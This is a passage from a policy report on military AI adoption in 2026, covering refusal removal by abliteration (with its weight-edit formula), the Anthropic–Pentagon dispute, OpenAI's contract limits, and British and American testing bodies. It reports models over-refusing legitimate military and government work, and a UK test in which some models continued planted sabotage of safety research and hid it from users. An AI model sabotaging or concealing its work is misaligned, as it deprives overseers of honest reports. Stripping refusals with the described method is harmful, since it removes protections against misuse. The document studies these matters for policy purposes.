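Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something more modest, such as answering questions that a model trained for the public may refuse. For example, soldiers need to know how terrorists build bombs in order to recognise and avoid them. If the army and the developer both want the model to answer that question, a model that does so and carries out every other lawful order can be very well aligned with both.

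Refusals interfere with legitimate military work. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans to write 221 realistic queries that a model might consider unsafe, then tested 31 public models on them. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2 percent. The veterans chose queries that were likely to cause refusals, so models would presumably refuse much less often in everyday military use. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

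They then tried to remove refusals from their own EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They used a technique called abliteration, which changes a model's weights without retraining it. The researcher feeds the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones and records the average internal activity for each. The difference between the two averages is a direction, r, that the model's activity tends to follow when it is about to refuse. With r scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that could push activity in that direction is replaced by

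W′ = W − r rᵀW,

which removes the push along r and leaves the rest of the matrix alone. In practice FitzGerald and colleagues removed different amounts at different layers, and used a search program to find good settings.

The table shows four of the versions they tested. Except for the share of queries answered, the figures are changes from the original model's score, and some of the small changes may be noise.

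| Version | Veterans' queries answered | Military tasks | General tasks | Truthfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Light removal | 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% | −6.9% | +4.2% |
| Moderate removal | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% | +4.4% |
| Heavy removal | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% | +5.8% |

The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions in subjects such as health and law. A lower score means that the model picks more wrong answers, which isn't the same as lying. The score fell early, when the model's military performance had barely changed, so general damage to the model doesn't easily explain the drop. The model also became, if anything, slightly better at following simple instructions. A buyer who measured only instruction-following and military performance would have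 considered the light version an improvement.

FitzGerald and colleagues read through the mistakes of the heavily altered models and found no pattern, only that the reasoning was wrong more often. That looks more like unreliability than a new objective. They didn't test whether the altered models deceived users or sabotaged tasks, so the experiment shows that removing refusals can change other behaviour, but not that it makes a model misaligned.

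### How the two could be linked

Training is one possible link. A developer might only want a military version of its model to discuss explosives, but the training could teach the model that rules in general don't apply to it. The models in the reward-hacking experiments generalised in a similar way, from cheating to wider misbehaviour.

FitzGerald and colleagues regard abliteration as a stopgap. They would rather redo the later stages of training without the data that teaches a model to refuse military work. They would keep many safety behaviours and remove only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. This might avoid the damage that abliteration does, but someone would have to decide which behaviours to remove. For example, training against deceptive content might stop a model from helping to deceive the enemy, but it might also help keep the model honest with its own commander.

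A custom version may also get less testing. Developers' published evaluations and outside researchers' findings mostly describe the public model and may not hold for a modified version. Only people with security clearances can examine a version that runs on classified networks. The disputed clause did include testing alongside refinement, but tests of only refusals and mission performance would have missed the fall in truthfulness that FitzGerald and colleagues found.

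Finally, refusals help prevent misuse. A model that rarely refuses will also help a thief who steals it or an officer who gives an unlawful order. It might follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document. In these cases the model is serving someone its operator didn't intend, even though its objectives haven't changed.

Developers can reduce that risk with safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. According to Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model built for classified networks, was customised for national security work but kept its refusals and classifiers. OpenAI, however, wrote that other companies, which it didn't name, had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Neither account is conclusive, because Zvi relied partly on private sources and OpenAI was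 defending its own deal against a competitor's.

### The classified networks and OpenAI's limits

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for work on classified networks. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI) and the startup Reflection AI. Anthropic was excluded because of a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. The agreements were meant to help staff combine data and make decisions faster. It was unclear which products they covered, and Reflection AI hadn't yet announced a commercial product.

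Having several suppliers follows the CNAS advice to avoid depending on one family of models. But the seven companies offer less variety than one might expect, because some are better known for computing services or chips than for frontier models, and the department had just excluded one of the few developers that build them.

OpenAI has published more about its terms than the others. Its contract for classified networks, agreed in February, permits "all lawful purposes", in keeping with the department's policy. OpenAI says the contract also bars domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause, as OpenAI quotes it, applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an article on the news site Transformer, argued that the protections were probably ineffective at best. OpenAI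 replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. It also runs its models only in the cloud, and considers this a barrier to fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device.

Two of the terms relate more directly to alignment. The contract repeats a Pentagon rule that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing to ensure that they "perform as intended in realistic environments". OpenAI also says that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will be involved and help improve the systems. It doesn't say how many there are, what they may look at, or whether they can stop a deployment. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, which might allow the company to stop one.

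In July 2026 OpenAI published broader principles, introduced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Under these, OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance or attempts to evade the law and oversight, and it won't support the use of force or other high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment". A person doesn't have to approve every action, but people must make informed decisions about what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long. OpenAI therefore doesn't rule out helping with targeting, but it promises to examine such work more closely.

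OpenAI says these principles are consistent with its February promise of no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but they seem somewhat looser. The July principles could allow an OpenAI model to direct a weapon that chose its own targets within an area and time limit set by a commander, which is hard to reconcile with the February promise.

OpenAI's principles are mostly about what governments may do with a model. The word "misalignment" appears once, where it means disagreement with a partner government. Some passages would also help with a model that pursued its own objectives. OpenAI acknowledges that people may defer to a system or be unable to understand it, and wants tools that make it practical to intervene and switch the system off. It also says people should deploy powerful AI only where a suitable person can oversee it. But it accepts that it may have limited visibility into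 sensitive work, and a developer that can't see how its model behaves in use may never learn of a fault.

The Intercept reports that when an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

### Office work and warfighting

The best-known measure of how widely the armed forces use these models is adoption of GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. SiliconANGLE reported that by May 2026 more than 1.3 million defence personnel had adopted the platform and built hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Those users were a little over 40 percent of the three million people Hegseth wanted it to reach.

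These figures count people and agents, not tasks, so they can't be divided into office work and warfighting. Office work seems to make up most of the total. The platform started with sensitive but unclassified work, and Albon's examples of how the services were using generative AI in 2025 were technical support and finding files. A tool with over a million users must also reach far beyond the staffs that plan operations. The May agreements could change the balance, because they bring more models to the networks where officers handle secret plans.

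The military has also used AI for warfighting, though not necessarily through GenAI.mil. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. User numbers are a poor guide to where alignment matters most. A few dozen analysts doing that work would be a tiny share of 1.3 million users, but a wrong objective in their system could do far more harm than one in a system used to draft a million emails.

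### How much leverage the contracts give

The 200 million dollars announced for each company was a ceiling, so it may overstate the department's leverage over developers. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, records that the department initially committed 1,999,998 dollars to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the announced value. By the end of March 2026, a month after the agreement on classified networks, the total had risen by one dollar. The awards to Anthropic and Google began with the same sum. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, committed more than that to OpenAI in a separate 3.5-million-dollar agreement for AI training.

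The real total may be higher. The department made these awards as "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules. Poulson points out that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. Classified work could also be funded separately.

Even the full ceiling would be small for these companies. Spread over two years, it comes to $100 million a year, or 1 percent of a $10 billion annual revenue. OpenAI and Google both have higher revenue than that. The sum recorded for OpenAI comes to about $1 million a year, or 0.01 percent of $10 billion.

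OpenAI is also willing to give up government revenue to gain users, so current income isn't its main reason for selling to the government. In September 2026 it agreed to waive its licence fee for American governments, normally 15 dollars per user per month, and to halve its usage charges (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). At the normal fee, 1.3 million users would bring in about 234 million dollars a year.

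A developer may want later and larger contracts, influence over how the government uses and regulates AI, or the standing that comes with military work. OpenAI says that the armed forces need strong models. Regardless of its own spending, the department can also threaten to restrict defence contractors' use of a developer's models. It could therefore have a good deal of influence over a developer while paying it very little.

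Money that small mainly limits what the department can get built. FitzGerald and colleagues think a good military model needs its later training redone. For two million dollars, nobody is likely to do that for a frontier model and then test the result thoroughly for hidden faults. Unless the developer pays the rest, the department will more probably get a lightly modified commercial model. Its alignment will then depend mostly on work the developer did for other customers, and on whether anyone checks what the modification changed.

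## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic more openly than any other AI developer. Their dispute began as a contract negotiation in autumn 2025 and was still in court in December 2026. Much of the correspondence is public because Anthropic sued, so the case is a better test than most others of whether a military customer can make developers give up safeguards.

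### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for the Department of Defense allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With both limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later a contract worth up to $200 million.

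In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a demand Hegseth extended to every AI vendor in his January memorandum. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email.

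Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

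Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he accepted that fully autonomous systems might one day be critical to national defence, but said that today's models weren't reliable enough to run them. He wrote that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on research to improve reliability.

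### The order, the designation and OpenAI's agreement

President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone doing business with the armed forces from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

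The formal letter, which reached the company on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. By then the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had begun to remove Claude, but Michael was still negotiating. On 2 March he had written a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and two days later he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

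OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and published an account of the terms the next day. The agreement permitted use for all lawful purposes but set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few days later, OpenAI revised it so that the bar on domestic surveillance explicitly covered personal data bought from commercial sources, the gap Amodei had described. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI similar to one it had punished Anthropic for keeping.

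In a message to staff on the day of the order, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
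| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a system so that it fails or is disrupted |
| Early ruling | Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

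Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She thought the government hadn't acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before he called the company a risk. Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to press reports in the court file. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. According to MeriTalk, it also covers eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

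The appeals court in Washington gave the government more latitude from the start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion. The fullest press account is *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain uses. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's motives were noble, but he reasoned that they don't matter under this law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because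 she thought this reading stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when they had shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed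 rulings that favoured the executive.

The full court had apparently not decided by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it. Michael confirmed on television on 20 November that he still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint doesn't match RedState's account of the case, in which Anthropic permitted weapons development, or Amodei's February statement, which listed operational planning among Claude's military uses. The armed forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

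### Who decides what the armed forces may do

Most of the dispute was about permitted use. The two limits were contract terms, and according to Lin's order, it was undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic couldn't alter a model once the department was running it. It also couldn't read the department's prompts, so it might never have known if the department had broken these terms. Claude Gov, the national security version, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

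Such limits face a serious democratic objection. Voters choose the president and Congress, which decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, but they cannot vote out Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, military policy would depend partly on the beliefs of a few managers. Somebody must also interpret the rules, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. An officer who needed an autonomous defence against incoming missiles might then have to wait for the company's approval.

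The department was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. To officials, this looked like a supplier reviewing their decisions. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Anthropic is not known to have acted to stop this use, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

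Anthropic replied to the democratic objection that it claimed no say over operations, only a right to decide what it sold. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. In a February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set the rules. His answer on surveillance is strong because he pointed to a question Congress had not settled. But a company's refusal to sell can do more harm when few others can make the product. If Hegseth had many other vendors, as he said, Anthropic's refusal did the department little harm. If only one company could build a model that the armed forces needed, its refusal would be close to the veto that Hegseth described.

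Neither argument depends on whether Claude pursues the objectives its users intend, so the government could have won this part of the dispute completely and still wanted well-aligned models.

### What each side claimed about the model

Amodei's argument against autonomous weapons was closer to alignment, although it was mainly about reliability. In an email to Michael, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", rather than from doubts about the department's expertise. Developers know their models' faults better than buyers do. If nobody approves each strike, people may die before anyone notices that the model has gone wrong.

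That argument supports strict testing better than it supports one rule for all weapons. A model that can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians in a city might still be good enough to shoot down missiles at sea. Anthropic could reply that nobody had yet shown which uses were safe, and that it had offered to help find out.

Anthropic also gave an alignment reason for the surveillance limit, although the public argument was almost entirely about civil liberties. It worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A system that goes beyond its instructions in this way is misaligned with the official who gave them, even if the request was lawful.

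If Amodei's account of the research offer is right, the department turned down a chance to make models more reliable in the uses it cared about. This is the case's most direct evidence of the department's priorities, and it suggests that the department valued reliability less than unrestricted access. But this is only one side's account, and the department may have preferred to do the research without Anthropic.

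Michael's main technical argument was that values trained into Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain. A developer trains a model according to its own idea of good behaviour, which the army may not share. Suppose a contractor uses Claude to help design body armour or write targeting software. If the model's values affected the result, neither the contractor nor the soldier who received it could easily tell. In his March memorandum, Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic's own researchers had shown with their sleeper-agent models that hidden behaviour can survive safety tests.

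The government produced little evidence that this had happened. It claimed that Anthropic could access a model on military systems, but it didn't explain how and later abandoned the claim. Anthropic showed that a deployed Claude model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before it is deployed. Lin faulted the government for not explaining why those tests weren't enough. The tests might well miss a hidden objective, but that would be equally true of a rival's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI.

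That concession weakened the case against Anthropic but should have made the department more worried about other developers. If training can hide unwanted values in Claude, it can hide them in models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. An alignment policy would involve checking all of them for hidden objectives. The department instead excluded only Anthropic and, by the end of the California case, relied mainly on the claim that it couldn't trust the company.

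Officials had better evidence of unwanted refusals. PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. In 2025 it also refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court relied on past refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them. Anthropic presumably hadn't wanted Claude to refuse these users, since it corrected the problem. Both developer and customer therefore had reason to treat the refusals as faults, and they could fix them without settling who controls military policy.

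### Whether developers learned to weaken safeguards

The two courts disagreed about why Anthropic was punished, and their explanations suggest different lessons for other developers. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the threats began only after the disagreement became public. A developer that accepts her explanation would learn to keep its objections private. The appeals court thought Anthropic had lost its place because it rejected the contract terms. A developer that accepts this view would instead relax its usage policy.

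Neither lesson requires changing how a model behaves, but Katsas's reasoning might encourage developers to do so. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, a company selling to the Pentagon has a legal reason to train in fewer refusals. The risk to alignment is smaller than this suggests, because the department would have no reason to punish a company for training a model to obey its commander and report honestly, even though that is also deliberate shaping. Alignment would be at risk if the department misjudged which refusals protected its own staff.

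Anthropic itself provides the clearest evidence that the Pentagon loosened a developer's terms. In autumn 2025, before Hegseth made any threat, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use through ordinary bargaining with a customer. It kept the last two restrictions even after it was later punished.

The effect on rivals is harder to isolate. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns, so their willingness to accept the department's terms can't be a reaction to Anthropic's punishment three days later. His January memorandum had also made those terms compulsory for everyone. OpenAI's July principles, which came after the punishment, were somewhat looser on autonomous weapons than its February promise. But that change concerned what customers may do with a model, and OpenAI says it turned down a request to make the model itself refuse less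 often.

Some employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about the risks of AI. OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in Washington. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over how quickly the company had made its Pentagon deal. The thirty-eight employees spoke publicly despite the risk they described, so their brief is better evidence that employees were afraid to speak than that they stayed silent. Outsiders could not count any employees who chose to say nothing.

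A Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). A company whose warnings are used against it in court may publish fewer of them. That would hurt alignment more directly than a change in contract terms, because outside researchers depend on developers to disclose faults.

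Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A less successful company might not have survived the same treatment, or might have given in sooner.

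In October, eight months after the ultimatum, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and David Robinson resigned. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic contributed to any of these departures, so they reveal little about the dispute.

The dispute shows that the American government is willing to use security powers against a domestic developer during a disagreement over contract terms, and that a developer can refuse and stay in business. It can't show how developers usually respond, because there is no similar company that went through the same year without being threatened to compare against. Comparing several developers' training instructions and safety budgets before and after February 2026 would provide better evidence. If they had all cut the same kind of safeguard soon afterwards and given the dispute as their reason, there would be a much stronger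 case that the dispute led them to do so.

### Anthropic's safety policy of 24 February

Anthropic's revised safety policy, which dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Despite the timing, the other evidence suggests that the Pentagon did not force the change.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. It also complained that government action on AI safety had been slow. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

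This reasoning was not new, since the version of the pledge that Hastings-Woodhouse cited in 2025 already made an exception for less cautious rivals. The pledge also governed when Anthropic would stop building more capable models, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use existing ones, so dropping it gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. Two days later Anthropic refused his actual demands, at the risk of losing billions of dollars, which is hard to explain if it was giving up safety commitments to please him.

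A company doesn't usually rewrite a policy of this kind in a day, so the meeting almost certainly didn't cause the change. But the negotiations had been going on since the autumn, and executives who expected a fight with the government might have been more reluctant to promise a pause that would also lose them their lead. Dated drafts of the policy would help to settle this, because if Anthropic had removed the pledge from a draft before the department asked for "all lawful uses", the timing would be a coincidence.

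Even if Anthropic's stated reasons are accepted, the government bears some responsibility. A company that won't stop alone might stop if the law required its rivals to stop too, and in February 2026 no federal law required that. If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, the lack of such a law did more to end its pledge than the Pentagon's threats did.

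## Government bodies that test models and fund alignment research

Even without a law, a government can work on alignment by testing models and funding research that companies neglect. Britain spends several times as much on its testing body as the United States does, although most frontier developers are American. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their testing body's name in 2025, so the two cases give some evidence on whether a focus on security lowers the priority of alignment.

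### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release, advises ministers and funds outside research. By early 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the science department that then ran it. AISI cannot block a release, and it depends on developers for access.

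The institute lists seven research areas, including alignment and control, which means overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned. The other areas include cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse and AI's influence on people, so only part of the £66 million goes to alignment.

In 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a UK government press release. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also received computing power.

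Some of that money came from charities and companies. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the funders, along with Canadian and Australian government bodies. A government-led fund can make companies less reluctant to pay for research that also benefits their rivals, because the rivals contribute too. Research on the faults of future systems needs steady funding, but the institute doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

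### A test for sabotage

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a test of four Anthropic models: Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both tested before release, and the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Companies increasingly use models to help with safety research, and a model that secretly sabotaged it could make later models less safe.

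The researchers wrote 297 scenarios in which a model, working as a research agent inside a frontier company, had to complete tasks without human help. The scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the work threatened the model's continued operation. Other models then graded the records, and people reviewed them for sabotage.

None of the four models sabotaged a task spontaneously. The researchers then gave each model a task history in which sabotage had already begun. A well-behaved model should point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

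Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers don't know why.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models would sabotage real research, because a model in normal use would rarely inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt, though it could happen where several models share a task. The finding that no model started sabotage on its own is more directly relevant to real use. However, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test.

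The institute also counted how often models refused to help with safety research. Earlier models often refused, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did. The institute treated this as an improvement, since a refusal leaves the work undone.

How much the testers can learn about a model depends on what its developer shares, so a company that shares less may receive a more favourable report. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an earlier round of testing that included OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models. The testers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, so they had less chance of detecting any plan that GPT-5's visible answers did not reveal.

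The sabotage test is strong evidence that a government body looks for misaligned behaviour, but weaker evidence that developers fix what it finds, because the institute's summary doesn't mention any changes Anthropic made in response.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department handled. He set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

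Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". But Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had shifted to a more focused remit. Beaumont had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

Whether the institute does less alignment work than before depends on how alignment is defined. Under the Pentagon's lexicon, which treats alignment as a matter of human preferences and values, an institute that leaves bias to others does less of it. Kyle still included alignment in the technical sense. He ended his letter by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said that the government must not ignore this.

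The institute's later actions were consistent with that warning. After changing its name, the AI Security Institute advertised for researchers to join its alignment and control teams, which it described as a way to counter loss of control. It launched the Alignment Project the same year. Beaumont reported that it had also expanded its alignment tests and begun a partnership with Google DeepMind that included monitoring models' written reasoning. Its alignment work grew, but not necessarily as a share of its total work, because its work on crime and cyberattacks grew too.

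In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The institute had political advantages even before the move, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI.

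### The American centre

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

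The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. It later made access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" because he thought AI had a branding problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order applied to the whole government, so the new name is not evidence of the centre's priorities.

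The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. The two funding comparisons differ mainly because only the second includes the loan.

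The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, who runs the office that oversees the centre, took over as acting director in August. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

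Outsiders can now see less of the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two people told Transformer that the tests continued, and Financial Express still listed all five companies as partners in August.

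The centre has expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. But it has had little influence on decisions. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested the blocked model a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president. In the documents published with their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but don't credit the American centre with any.

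### Closer to the White House

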